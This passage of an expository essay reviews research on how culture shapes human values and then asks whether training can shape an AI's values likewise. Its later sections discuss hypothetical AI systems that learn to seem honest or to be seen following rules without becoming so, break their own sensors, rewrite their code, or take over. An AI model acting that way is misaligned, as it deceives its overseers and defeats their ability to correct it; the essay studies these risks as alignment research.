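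These children heard about race throughout the school day, and the Hitler Youth, which they had to join, continued the lessons. Its official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth think schools and youth groups mattered more than other propaganda, because the effect was no larger in towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. That inference is reasonable, but it can't be tested directly by comparing towns with and without this teaching, because schools and the Hitler Youth taught the same ideas everywhere. For the same reason, nobody can separate the effect of schools from that of the Hitler Youth. The children also lived through the war and Germany's defeat, which may have affected their views.

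Men born in the 1920s should have absorbed the same lessons, but they were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that this is because the most fanatical of them volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in large numbers. They found that fewer men of that age survived in places with more anti-Semitic activity, which supports this explanation.

The effect was larger where prejudice was already common. Voigtländer and Voth measured older prejudice by the votes that anti-Semitic parties won between 1890 and 1912. With their main controls, the estimate is:

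extra share of committed anti-Semites among people born in the 1930s = 4.3 + 0.4 × v

Here *v* is the parties' percentage of the vote, and the result is in percentage points. Growing up under the Nazis added 4.3 points where the parties had won nothing and 8.3 points where they had won 10% of the vote. At 10%, existing prejudice thus nearly doubled the effect, but indoctrination seems to have worked without it too. The 4.3 figure is uncertain because Voigtländer and Voth also entered zero for towns where no anti-Semitic party stood, and some people there may have been just as prejudiced. The survey also recorded where people lived at the time they were surveyed, and some of them must have grown up elsewhere.

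### Does schooling work only when it agrees with home?

The German results support the common view that children keep the morals they learn at school if their families, friends and neighbours already agree with them. Children then hear the same lessons after school and win approval for repeating them. They may also be more willing to believe a teacher who confirms what they have heard at home. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), an earlier paper, found evidence that anti-Semitism passed from parents to children. In the towns where indoctrination had produced the most extremists, even people born after 1945 were more anti-Semitic than one would expect from the old voting records.

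China provides evidence against the explanation. Students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party had somewhat different political views from other students, but the new textbooks did not change their views significantly more. This is a fairly crude test, since parents can join the Party for career reasons and a small difference would be hard to detect in one survey. Still, the textbooks changed the attitudes of students at Peking University, which has a reputation for liberal students who are critical of the government.

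The Riverside classes fit the explanation loosely. Many Californian students have probably considered eating less meat, and they may know vegetarians who would approve. Giving up luxuries to help the poor is less popular. Students who had just read Singer's argument for it were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid large spending on luxuries. They may have resented the moralizing, or Singer may have made them realize how much they would have to give up.

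The character programmes are the hardest case for the explanation that moral teaching works better when people already agree with it. Few parents object to lessons in honesty and respect, so these programmes should have been among the most successful. But most children were already getting similar lessons at home and in ordinary classes, because nearly everyone agreed with them. People also agreed with what Nazi schools taught, at least in some towns, but those schools pushed children much further than the old prejudice had gone. Agreement may help most when a school demands more than people already practise, in a direction they won't resist.

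Other differences between the efforts, including what researchers measured, could also explain their results. The meat class took 50 minutes and the Chinese politics course three years, while a child born in 1930 could spend her whole schooling under the Nazis, when hardly anyone was free to contradict them in public. A Riverside student faces a clear choice at every lunch, but a nine-year-old who resolves to be kinder has to notice when kindness is called for. The German study recorded opinions and the Chinese study mostly opinions, while the American trials also recorded conduct, which Kohlberg's critics would expect to be harder to change.

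If Byrnes is right about approval, the people a learner admires after the lessons end should matter more than the lessons themselves. A boy in the Hitler Youth could win his leaders' admiration even if his parents despised them. A student who leaves a class on factory farming goes to lunch with her friends, and the receipts don't show what her friends ordered.

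## How far culture can redirect a drive

Students who buy less meat after a class may still want it as much as before, so showing that culture strongly steers drives requires cases in which people's desires changed. Some of the best evidence concerns which bodies people find attractive.

### Television and the ideal body in Nicaragua

People in rich countries tend to prefer slimmer women than people in poor countries do. Television might explain this, but so might food, because a heavier woman is better protected where meals are uncertain. Countries with more television usually have more food as well, so comparing countries can't separate the two explanations.

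In *Television Consumption Drives Perceptions of Female Body Attractiveness*, Boothroyd, Jucker and colleagues (2019) studied villages on the Caribbean coast of Nicaragua. Some villages had electricity and others nearby did not, though most people in both lived by farming and fishing. People watched an average of 0.4 hours of television a week in one village and 15.4 hours in another.

The researchers asked 299 people from seven villages to rate photographs of 50 women, who ranged from emaciated to obese, and used the ratings to estimate which body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) each person liked best. People who watched more television preferred slimmer women, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and education. Watching about 3.4 hours a week instead of an hour or less was associated with a preferred BMI one point lower, or about 2.3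 kilograms for a Nicaraguan woman of average height. Four years of schooling was associated with a similar difference. The time since a person's last meal made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the food explanation.

People who already liked slim women might have chosen to watch more television, so Boothroyd and colleagues ran an experiment with 71 villagers who saw very little of it. Each villager adjusted a computer-generated figure until it looked ideal, spent about 15 minutes picking favourites from pairs of fashion models, and then adjusted more figures. One group saw only thin models and the other only plus-size ones. Afterwards, the group that had seen thin models preferred a body about 1.8 BMI points slimmer than the other group did.

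The experiment makes it likely that pictures can change which bodies people find attractive, but nobody measured how long the change lasted. In laboratory studies, similar effects on how people see faces last from a few minutes to a week. The villagers may have come to associate a certain shape with glamour, or seeing that shape often may have changed what looked normal to them. People in one village still preferred larger bodies after six years of mains electricity, which fits the theory badly. Television seems to have modestly shifted people's preferences, within a range of bodies that many people already liked.

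### Waiting for a marshmallow and waiting for a gift

Culture can also affect how long people wait before acting on a drive. In *Cultures Crossing*, Yanaoka and colleagues (2022) gave four- and five-year-olds either a marshmallow or a small wrapped gift. A child who left it alone until the experimenter came back, up to 15 minutes later, would get a second one. The table shows the median waiting times.

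| | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan (80 children) | 15.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| United States (58 children) | 3.7 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

Greater self-control alone would not explain why Japanese children waited longer than American children for food but not for gifts. Yanaoka and colleagues explain the pattern by custom. In Japan, people usually wait to eat until everyone has their food and they have said "Itadakimasu" together. American children often wait days to open the presents under a Christmas tree, while Japanese children commonly find theirs beside the bed and open them at once. Parents' reports support the explanation for food, since Japanese children who were more used to waiting at meals waited longer for the marshmallow but not significantly longer for the gift.

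The Japanese children seemed to want marshmallows about as much as the American children did. On a five-point scale, they rated eating one at 4.2 on average and the Americans at 4.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Japanese children had apparently learned a habit of holding back. The gift results are harder to interpret, because nobody measured habits of waiting for gifts, and every American child who rated opening a gift gave it the top score. Some of the American children may have waited because a second gift was worth more to them.

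### What twins and adopted children show

Both of these studies compare people who grew up in different places. Twin and adoption studies usually compare people within one society, and their results seem to be evidence against strong cultural steering. Brothers and sisters have the same parents and often the same school and church, so if upbringing shapes adults deeply, growing up together should make them alike.

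Researchers divide the differences between people into three parts. A is the part due to genes whose effects simply add up. C is the part due to the shared environment, which means whatever makes siblings raised together alike apart from their genes. E is everything else, including luck and errors of measurement. Identical twins have all their genes in common, and fraternal twins have on average half of the genes that vary between people. This gives two equations:

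identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = ½A + C

Suppose identical twins' scores for sociability correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives A, the share of variation due to genes, which is 0.50. C, the share due to the environment twins have in common, is then 0, and E, the share due to everything else, is 0.50. If the fraternal twins' scores had correlated at 0.40, A would be only 0.20 and C would be 0.30. According to Byrnes's essay *Heritability*, studies of adults in rich countries usually find results close to the first example.

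Adoption offers a more direct test. *Personality Genomics* explains that unrelated children who grow up in the same home share an upbringing but no more genes than strangers do. Any resemblance between them therefore suggests an effect of the shared environment. Byrnes reports that adoption studies, too, usually find little such effect on adult personality. According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols studied 850 sets of twins and concluded that the environment still accounts for at least half of the variation in personality, but that twins share little of the environment that matters.

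The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. Parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, though studies of parents who were wrong about which kind they had suggest that this matters little. *Heritability of personality*, a meta-analysis, puts the genetic share at 47% in twin studies but 22% in family and adoption studies. Byrnes thinks the gap arises because many genes work in combination. Fraternal twins share about half their genes but only about a quarter of their gene pairs, so they resemble each other less than the equations assume. The equations then overestimate A and underestimate C, which could hide a small effect of upbringing.

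Estimates of the shared environment's effect also depend on who rates a person's character. *Personality and peer groups in adolescence* reports that the shared environment accounted for an average of 11% of the variation in teachers' ratings of adolescents. The effect of growing up in one ordinary home rather than another is therefore probably small, but not zero. Adoption studies provide much less evidence about extreme homes, because few adoptive parents are destitute or violent.

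### Inherited strength and a learned target

Personality questionnaires mostly measure how strong a person's traits are, such as how anxious or outgoing she is, so they can miss a large cultural effect on what she is anxious about or whom she socializes with.

On an imaginary island, people in the north admire wrestlers and people in the south admire poets. Four pairs of identical twins are separated at birth, one raised in the north and the other in the south. As adults, they practise for the following number of hours a week.

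| Pair | Twin in the north | Twin in the south |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours of wrestling | 4 hours of poetry |
| 2 | 9 hours of wrestling | 8 hours of poetry |
| 3 | 14 hours of wrestling | 15 hours of poetry |
| 4 | 20 hours of wrestling | 19 hours of poetry |

The twins' hours of practice correlate at 0.99, so genes explain almost all of the differences in how hard people practise. Whether a twin wrestles or writes poems depends entirely on where he grew up, so his genes don't help predict it. A researcher who recorded only the hours would miss this and wrongly conclude that genes explain almost everything about practising.

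*Religious affiliation in twins and their parents* (1990) analysed the religious affiliations of 3,810 pairs of Australian twins and their parents. Several kinds of cultural inheritance shaped affiliation, and mothers had more influence than fathers. Genes had only a moderate effect, and only in women who no longer lived with their twin.

Genes have more influence on how religious people are. Tsuang and colleagues asked American twins who had served in Vietnam about their sense of a relationship with God and their religious practices. Koenig and colleagues asked American adults how religious they were and how religious they had been growing up. The percentages are rounded, so one row adds up to only 90.

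| Study | What the twins described | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuang and colleagues | Relationship with God | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Tsuang and colleagues | Religious practices | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Koenig and colleagues | Religiousness while growing up | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Koenig and colleagues | Religiousness as an adult | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Adults may misremember their childhood, but Koenig (2008) found the same trend in twins questioned at 14 and again at 18, and in others questioned at 20 and again at 25. A girl whose parents take her to Mass every Sunday has little choice. Once she leaves home, she can decide how often to go, and she may still call herself a Catholic if she never goes.

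Politics is one case where a drive's strength and its target don't separate neatly. Byrnes cites a study by Hatemi and McDermott in which the shared environment strongly affected which party people identified with, but not whether they were liberal or conservative overall. Ideology surely includes what a person wants as well as how strongly she wants it. Upbringing seems to have shaped people's party loyalty here, while genes and individual experience had more to do with their values.

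### Parents, peers and the child's own choices

The psychologist Judith Rich Harris took such results as evidence that parents matter much less than most people think. In *The Nurture Assumption* (1998), she argued that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children. Accents are her most convincing example. A boy in Leeds whose parents speak English with a Polish accent will soon sound like his local friends. Harris thought this made sense, because he will spend his adult life among people of his own generation.

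The twin studies support Harris's doubts about parents better than they support her claim about peers. Brothers who attend the same school share much of their peer culture, so its influence should also show up as shared environment. Harris could reply that brothers often have different friends, but Byrnes cites a review by Turkheimer and Waldron in which measured differences in siblings' friendships, teachers and treatment by parents had no detectable effect on how the siblings turned out. Friends may still matter in ways too particular to measure, such as when one happens to know about a job.

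Byrnes gives the child a larger role. He objects to saying that adults "socialize" children, because the child's own brain works out whom to admire, what to copy and whether to keep it. Many adolescents stop admiring their parents, at least for a while. This helps him explain sudden changes in custom, such as when most American mothers stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-20th century. Such a change is much easier to explain if people take their cues from whomever they currently respect than if they simply absorb what their parents did.

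Parents can still make children aware of a possibility. Byrnes gives the example of Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. An average American has about a one in 100,000 chance of living there, but someone who grew up there has a much higher chance because she knows what life there is like. He thinks such effects are largest for things a person might otherwise never discover, such as needlework. Everyone discovers lying, however, and has tried it many times by adulthood. In Byrnes's view, people then keep lying if it suits them and stop if it doesn't.

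This conclusion is discouraging for a parent who wants to raise an honest child, but it may be too strong. According to Byrnes's own theory of approval, whether lying suits a person depends partly on what the people she admires think of liars, and her culture limits whom she can admire.

### What a whole society shares

Twin studies can detect an influence only if it differs between the people in the study. For example, in the Mexican village where nearly everyone eats chili, a twin study would miss the custom that led them to eat it.

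Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, develop this objection. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from their genes:

heritability = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance)

Suppose genes contribute 4 units of variance to children's reading scores and the children's surroundings contribute 8. Heritability is then 4/12, or 0.33. If schools start teaching every child to read the same way, surroundings may contribute only 1 unit. Heritability would then rise to 4/5, or 0.80, although no child's genes have changed.

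Uchiyama and colleagues describe a very similar case in a study of twins' reading and spelling scores. In Sweden and Norway, the heritability of the scores was 0.33 in kindergarten, when some parents taught their children to read and others didn't, and 0.79 a year later, after formal lessons had begun. In Australia, where lessons begin in kindergarten, it was 0.84 in kindergarten and 0.80 the year after. The high figures partly reflect how uniform the lessons were.

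Twin studies also draw mostly on Western populations, which accounted for 94% of the pairs in a collection of nearly all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012. They therefore provide little evidence about how a child from Ohio would have turned out if raised among BaYaka foragers.

Uchiyama and colleagues claimed in their preprint that ignoring culture systematically inflates estimates of heritability. They left this claim out of the abstract of the published paper (2021), where they wrote instead that heritability depends on factors such as how fast innovations spread and how much diversity a society tolerates. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a culture that offers people more varied lives could lower heritability.

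Culture could have large effects that twin studies miss, but finding them requires comparing societies or following one society as it changes. Even if being raised in Japan rather than Colorado matters a great deal, the differences between two ordinary families in Colorado may matter very little.

### How drives push back on norms

On Byrnes's account, people can learn to admire almost anything, but in every society they still feel hunger, pain and affection. A custom of going without supper is harder to keep than one of sharing supper with friends, because people have to resist hunger every evening. Byrnes therefore expects innate drives to push norms gently and constantly towards what people would like anyway.

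Even a gentle push can make a large difference over time. Suppose that each year a share *a* of the people who don't keep a fast take it up, and a share *d* of those who do keep it give it up. The numbers joining and leaving balance when

share of people who fast = a / (a + d)

If *a* and *d* are both 2%, half the population ends up fasting. If hunger raises *d* to 6%, only a quarter does. But if admired elders also fast and this raises *a* to 18%, the share rises to three quarters, even though hunger still makes people give up at the same rate.

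Other drives often help people keep a fast. During Ramadan, Muslims who fast eat and drink nothing from dawn to sunset, then break the fast, often with family and friends. Small children and people who are ill don't have to fast. The hunger may help to keep the practice going, since going hungry is a hard-to-fake sign of faith. Fasting shows that a norm can oppose a strong drive for centuries if it has enough support and the sacrifices are limited, but not that people who fast stop wanting food.

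Nobody has measured how strong this push is across norms in general. Comfortable norms are common, but that is weak evidence for the push, because groups whose members regularly ate too little or neglected their friends might not have lasted long enough for anyone to study them.

### Children's houses on the kibbutz

The founders of Israel's kibbutzim, which began as communal farms, tried to change family life. On most kibbutzim, children slept from infancy in a children's house with others their own age. Caregivers looked after them, and they spent a few hours with their parents in the late afternoon. The founders wanted to free women from housework and to raise children who felt they belonged to the whole community.

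The children still became attached to their parents, though the arrangement seems to have affected the bond. In 1994, Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared about 50 kibbutz babies who all spent the day in group care. Some slept at home and others in the children's house. Of those who slept at home, 80% were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48% of those who slept in the children's house. Secure attachment means roughly that a baby turned to its mother for comfort after a short separation and soon calmed down. Since the babies' days were similar, the nights apart probably explain much of the difference.

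Many parents, especially mothers, were also unhappy with the arrangement and asked to have their children at home at night. By the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had almost entirely given up communal sleeping. This may be partly because an innate drive prevailed over ideology, but families also had larger flats by then, and ideas about childhood had changed in the rest of Israel.

Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages between people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same children's group, although no rule forbade them. The anthropologist Edvard Westermarck had proposed that people innately lose sexual interest in those they live with as small children. Genes can't specify who a person's siblings are, but they might produce sexual indifference to whoever was always around in early childhood. If so, the kibbutzim unintentionally directed that indifference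 at unrelated people by raising children together in children's houses.

Later interviews make this less certain. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported in 2009 that many people raised on kibbutzim remembered being attracted to members of their own group. Some may have held back because a romance would have been awkward in such a close group. If so, an unwritten norm prevented the marriages, rather than a lack of attraction.

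### Wrong's warning about oversocialized people

The founders of the kibbutzim hoped that children with the right upbringing would want what the community needed. In 1961, the American sociologist Dennis Wrong accused his fellow sociologists of making a similar assumption. In *The Oversocialized Conception of Man in Modern Sociology*, he objected to explaining social order mainly by saying that people internalize norms and want each other's approval. He accepted that people do both, but he thought sociologists had begun to write as if anyone who had internalized a norm would automatically obey it, and as if hardly any other motive could compete with the desire for approval.

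Dennis Wrong drew on Sigmund Freud, who had described conscience as being in conflict with a person's drives. A man can sincerely believe that adultery is wrong, commit it and feel terrible afterwards. Another can feel guilty about a wish he never acts on. If learning the norm had removed the wish, he would have nothing to feel guilty about. People also sometimes pursue sex, money or power knowing that everyone they respect will disapprove.

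Wrong thought that social life shapes people thoroughly but never makes them perfect copies of its rules, and he did not think that innate drives dictate what a society looks like. His warning applies only partly to Byrnes, who counts hunger, pain and affection as innate drives alongside approval. But it is a good reason to be careful with evidence from behaviour. A woman in the last hour of a fast may stir a pot of soup without tasting it, and an observer could easily mistake her restraint for a lack of hunger.

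## Whether training can do for an AI what culture does for a child

An AI does not get hungry during a fast unless its developers have built in something like hunger. With fewer drives to push back, it might seem even easier for a culture to steer than a child. The psychologist Steven Hayes, in *Moral Education of AI*, argues that people who want a moral AI will have to raise it the way they raise moral humans. He warns that constant flattery and pressure to please produce a poor thinker. The reasoning behind such proposals is roughly this:

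1. Children get many of their values from their culture.
2. They can do so because of certain mechanisms, such as selective copying and the desire for approval.
3. Training gives an AI the same mechanisms, or substitutes that work well enough.
4. Training can therefore direct what an AI values.

A modest version of the claim about children is true. Culture largely determines which religion people belong to, and a Nazi upbringing left hatred that lasted sixty years. But growing up in one ordinary home rather than another seems to change adult personality very little. Anyone who hopes to bring up an AI well should therefore compare its developers to a whole society rather than to parents. This comparison supports the idea that training can shape an AI as culture shapes a child, because developers control far more of what an AI reads than parents control of what a child hears.

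People also mostly turn out fairly kind to each other, which *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* treats as a success worth explaining. In the comments, one reader suggests finding out how human learning produces kindness and copying it, as the Wright brothers learned from birds without repeating their evolution. Another objects that people are much less kind to weaker creatures, and that a powerful AI might treat us as we treat ants.

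The first reader replies that ordinary human learning may need only a small improvement. Suppose only one person in 1,000 is kind enough to the weak. Picking out that person takes log₂(1,000), or about 10, yes-or-no choices that each halve the field. The arithmetic is right, but the argument works only if somebody can recognize that person, which is hard because few of the candidates have ever had much power over anyone.

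### Raising a model instead of training it

Developers build a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly.

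Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, think values come too late in training. By the end of pretraining, a model has learned most of its patterns of reasoning from authors with all kinds of values. They think post-training changes only the surface, like putting lipstick on a pig, and that this is why people can so easily trick models into misbehaving. They would rewrite the pretraining text so that a model learns its skills and values together and cannot easily use one without the other. They propose five changes.

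| Proposal | What would change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-person perspective | An "I" observes everything in the text | "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", followed by the novel |
| Lived experience | Facts come with a setting and a meaning | The "I" reads about a scientist who faked data and reflects on how one lie required more |
| Social interaction | The "I" takes part in conversations | A grandfather says that kind people receive kindness, and the "I" agrees |
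| Ordered material | Simple ideas come before difficult ones | Definitions of honesty, then historical corruption, then dilemmas in medicine, law and journalism |
| Early commitment | The text expresses the chosen values from the first token | All of the above |

Some of these examples resemble good moral education. The story of the scientist gives a reason for honesty, much as a mother does when she explains why another child is crying. But the grandfather recommends kindness because it benefits the person who is kind, and a model that learned exactly that lesson would have no reason to be kind to anyone who couldn't return the favour. The model also learns to predict both the grandfather's lines and those of the "I", whereas a child listening to him only has to work out what to say back.

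Aydin and colleagues admit that somebody would have to choose the values, but they don't think anyone would need to write them down as a code, since many children become decent people without being able to recite the rules they follow. Companies might also dislike a model that is harder to adapt to new products. Existing models would have to rewrite the text, since there is too much of it for human staff. These models' values are easy to subvert, but nobody would be trying to subvert them while they worked. Aydin and colleagues expect the new model to hold the same values much more firmly than the existing models do.

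That is the least secure step. Keeping attackers away protects the text from deliberate tampering, but not from the teacher's everyday faults, which the new model would also learn early and deeply. Aydin and colleagues call their paper food for thought and report no experiment. Their best evidence is earlier work on using human preferences during pretraining, which they find encouraging.

### Does the training matter more than the machine?

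In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues more generally that the training data and training procedure of a sufficiently capable AI matter more than its transistors or type of neural network. He thinks alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems good aims, should learn to be good parents.

Viteri grants that AI systems and people differ in many ways, but he thinks the need to work well makes minds more alike. Accurate image classifiers, for example, tend to develop similar detectors for curves. He thinks values are built from concepts and may converge for the same reason. To invent modern AI, octopuses would first have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade. That would have required huge numbers of octopuses to cooperate, and Viteri expects they would have ended up with reasonably human values.

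Viteri's argument is weakest where it moves from cooperation to kindness. He notes that one could imagine a civilization that cooperates superbly to make paperclips, and he leaves the missing argument for later. He also expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise. If so, the pressure towards good values would come too late to help us, and we would have to rely entirely on the AI's upbringing.

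Byrnes replied that Viteri had not said what kind of AI was having this childhood, and that a rock would learn nothing from a loving family. When Viteri answered that he was talking about an AI, Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, in a body that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard. It would then play itself for ten years and learn nothing from family life except which chess positions are good. It would lack the drive to play that leads human children to play with each other.

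Viteri had in mind something closer to a language model, which learns by predicting what comes next. Byrnes thought a child who learned this way would be very odd. When the mother said "How are", the AI would continue "you doing, my sweet child?", because that is what she was about to say. Being hungry would never lead it to say "I'm hungry". Even if engineers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal doesn't help predict what other people say.

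Viteri suggested a different arrangement, in which the AI also takes actions and learns to make its surroundings more predictable. Another reader asked whether the AI could do that most easily by breaking its own sensors. Viteri eventually agreed that programmers have to build something in, but he thinks a little would be enough. This concession matters because a childhood can shape an AI only if the AI already tends to respond to it in the right way. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how much programmers must supply.

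### Copying by prediction and copying by desire

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models and children absorb culture in different ways. He says pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same place. Children don't learn to act this way. When a girl watches someone skateboard, her brain may learn to predict what she will see next, but moving her own legs takes quite different signals. She will try skateboarding only if she wants to, and she is less likely to want to if she despises the skateboarder.

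Suppose a woman with no social drives sees a man queue for ice cream. She learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but she will join the queue only if she likes ice cream. Most people would also feel a slight pull to do what he is doing, especially if they admired him. Byrnes attributes that pull to innate rewards. On his account, learning to predict better can help a person get what she already wants, but it doesn't create new desires.

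A reader who discussed this with Byrnes thinks he underrates the role of prediction in people. The reader argues that much of the morality that matters for AI comes from culture, which people absorb into their general model of the world. Before the 18th century, the reader says, almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. Human instincts have hardly changed since then, but people developed a wider compassion through reasoning and reading, and some now feel it deeply. The reader would rather give power to a being with the morality of Claude Opus, a language model, than to a person chosen at random.

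The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a fuller version of this view in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He thinks human values depend mainly on a web of concepts that people learn largely through language. Culture and past behaviour determine which concepts lie close together, such as whether "pig" is nearer to "dog" or to "bacon". Rewards can then make some concepts feel good and others bad. People can also rearrange the web by thinking things over in words.

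Byrnes answers that every moral movement draws on something people already feel, such as compassion, spite or a sense of injustice. Nobody campaigns, for example, for trees to have an even number of leaves. This is a good reply, but he and Millidge disagree less than they first seem to, since both think that rewards make ideas matter to people. The history of slavery suggests that ideas can greatly change whom people feel compassion for, but it doesn't show that learning to predict other people could produce compassion in someone who had none.

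Language models differ from children in a way that partly supports the upbringing argument, because a model copies people without having to want to, as a child does. Byrnes accepts that a language model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it isn't secretly callous, since it inherits its tendencies from people. He expects this evidence to weaken as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training.

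The philosopher William Ratoff draws a stronger conclusion, which Beren Millidge (2022) summarizes in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing*. Some theories hold that brains both learn and act by reducing errors in their predictions. Ratoff argues that an AI that worked this way and learned from human behaviour would be fairly moral and wouldn't try to take over the world, even if it were superintelligent, because most human behaviour is like that. But hardly anyone has had a realistic chance to take over the world, so we can't infer much from human behaviour about what people would do with one. History also includes many conquerors who took as much as they could.

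### Whom a model copies, and who it is

Children copy some people more than others, but pretraining doesn't weight text by who wrote it. If 70% of the bean recipes in the text use chili, a well-trained model will predict chili about 70% of the time. This is random copying, or D = 0 in Boyd and Richerson's formula. A model does learn whom people respect, but it can write like a quack as readily as like an eminent surgeon, depending on the context.

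Developers therefore have to do the selecting for the model. They can leave texts out, repeat the good ones or rewrite everything, and in post-training they can reward one way of answering over others. These methods are powerful substitutes for prestige bias, and in one respect better, since parents can't remove a bad influence from their child's class. But a model that has only seen approved text may have learned nothing about how to choose whom to learn from, whereas a child who has learned whom to trust can keep choosing after she leaves home.

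A child is also one continuing person. If she lies to her mother on Monday, she has to face her on Tuesday, and other people's memories of her help keep her consistent. Pretraining usually shuffles its texts, so a model may go from a sermon to a fraudster's email with nothing to connect them. Aydin and colleagues call the result a mixture of personas, and they want the "I" in their rewritten text to unify them. The model would learn knowledge, skills and values all through the same character, which it would then play by default.

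This might work, but if every text begins with "Today I'm reading", those words carry almost no information, and the model could learn them as a formula that doesn't affect how it treats the rest of the text. Aydin and colleagues leave open whether the "I" would be a real person or a stable simulation. For safety, it matters more whether the character would keep its values when somebody gave it a strong reason to drop them.

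### A high score and a wish for approval

Human feedback seems to be the part of training most like a parent's smile. People rate answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. But this can happen without the model wanting high ratings, just as a breeder can make dogs gentler without the dogs wanting to please the breeder. Training might leave a model with a habit of honesty, the aim of getting high ratings, or a concern for what people would think if they knew everything, and all three could earn the same ratings.

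Parents face a milder version of the problem. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a child whose parents punish him for stealing. He learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and a few people, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes thinks an AI would be more like those few. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. He expects the robot to want him to notice it following rules, rather than to become proud of following them.

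The button's reward depends on what Byrnes can see, while Approval Reward also responds to imagined disapproval. A lie that nobody discovers therefore lowers a person's reward but not the robot's.

Language models complicate this picture, because they learned from people who have Approval Reward. Byrnes says they behave to some extent as if they had it too. Pessimists think this behaviour is fake or will break down as models become more powerful, and Byrnes doesn't know whether they are right.

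Parkinson and colleagues spoiled the reward for their rats, and an experimenter could try something similar with a model by convincing it that the people who judge its answers now prefer flattery, or that nobody will ever check what it says. If it then became less honest, its honesty had probably depended on the judges' approval. If it stayed honest, that would be evidence that it was aiming at honesty itself, provided it believed the experimenter. Just stopping the ratings wouldn't be enough, because a model whose training has finished would go on answering as before, whatever it was aiming at.

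### Why a loving family is not enough

Byrnes worries most about a different kind of AI, which nobody has built yet. It would learn mainly by acting and receiving rewards, as he thinks the brain does, and it would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do roughly anything a person can. Its programmers could choose any reward function they liked. Byrnes sums up his proposal for it in *Two paths forward* (2026), another chapter of his series:

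suitable social drives + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

He includes the drives because a good upbringing has no effect on a creature that isn't built to respond to it. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with great affection and firm rules, and some of those people lost limbs. Some birds, by contrast, have innate rewards that make them follow their parents, according to Asterisk. The birds still have to learn from experience which animal to follow, but they start out ready to learn it.

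Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made the same argument in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to the mistake of expecting a lever to work after someone has removed it from its machine. Affection works as a lever on a child only because evolution built the machinery that responds to it. Yudkowsky accepted that a grown AI would depend on its environment, but only in ways that follow from its design, so having kind programmers would not by itself make it kind. A machine that wants only to make paperclips would still want paperclips after years with loving parents.

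The wolf is a slightly unfair example, because it has drives that conflict with family life and an AI might have no such drives. But an AI that learns from reward needs a source of reward, and if that source has no connection to people's feelings, the AI will treat their affection as just another fact about its surroundings.

Even if an AGI had the right drives, its childhood might have little lasting influence. The AGI Byrnes describes would keep learning after its programmers released it, and it might drop whatever lessons didn't suit it, as grown children do when they move to a distant city. He suggests assuming at first that childhood hardly matters, then correcting that assumption. Upbringing does have some lasting effect, since people from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life. An AGI's childhood could also matter if the AGI acted irreversibly while its early lessons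 were still fresh, or rewrote its own code to make them permanent.

If programmers did copy human social drives, Byrnes thinks raising the AGI in a loving family would probably work, but slowly. Computer chips operate about ten million times as fast as neurons. Even if they ran the brain's procedures 10,000 times less efficiently, an AGI would think 1,000 times as fast as a person and could live through 20 years in about a week. Talking to its family for 5,000 hours would take another 30 weeks, day and night, so a rival who skipped that step would finish first.

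Byrnes suggests that an AGI could learn mostly from videos, which programmers can speed up. Programmers could also label which people in the videos deserve admiration. Videos could support sympathy, since the AGI could see people suffer or enjoy themselves. But the AGI couldn't get approval from videos, because nobody in a video is thinking about the viewer, so Byrnes would still include some conversations with real people.

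The AGI would also have to recognize which beings its social drives apply to. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for things like faces, voices and ways of walking, though people can still disagree about whether flies and bees count. An AGI whose detectors were too narrow might care as little about people as people do about bacteria. If they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

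### Learning to seem honest

In the person-first pathway, admiration for a person comes before the new desire. For example, programmers might make an AGI want the approval of Hugh, who values honesty. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes fears that the AGI would learn to seem honest to Hugh without becoming honest.

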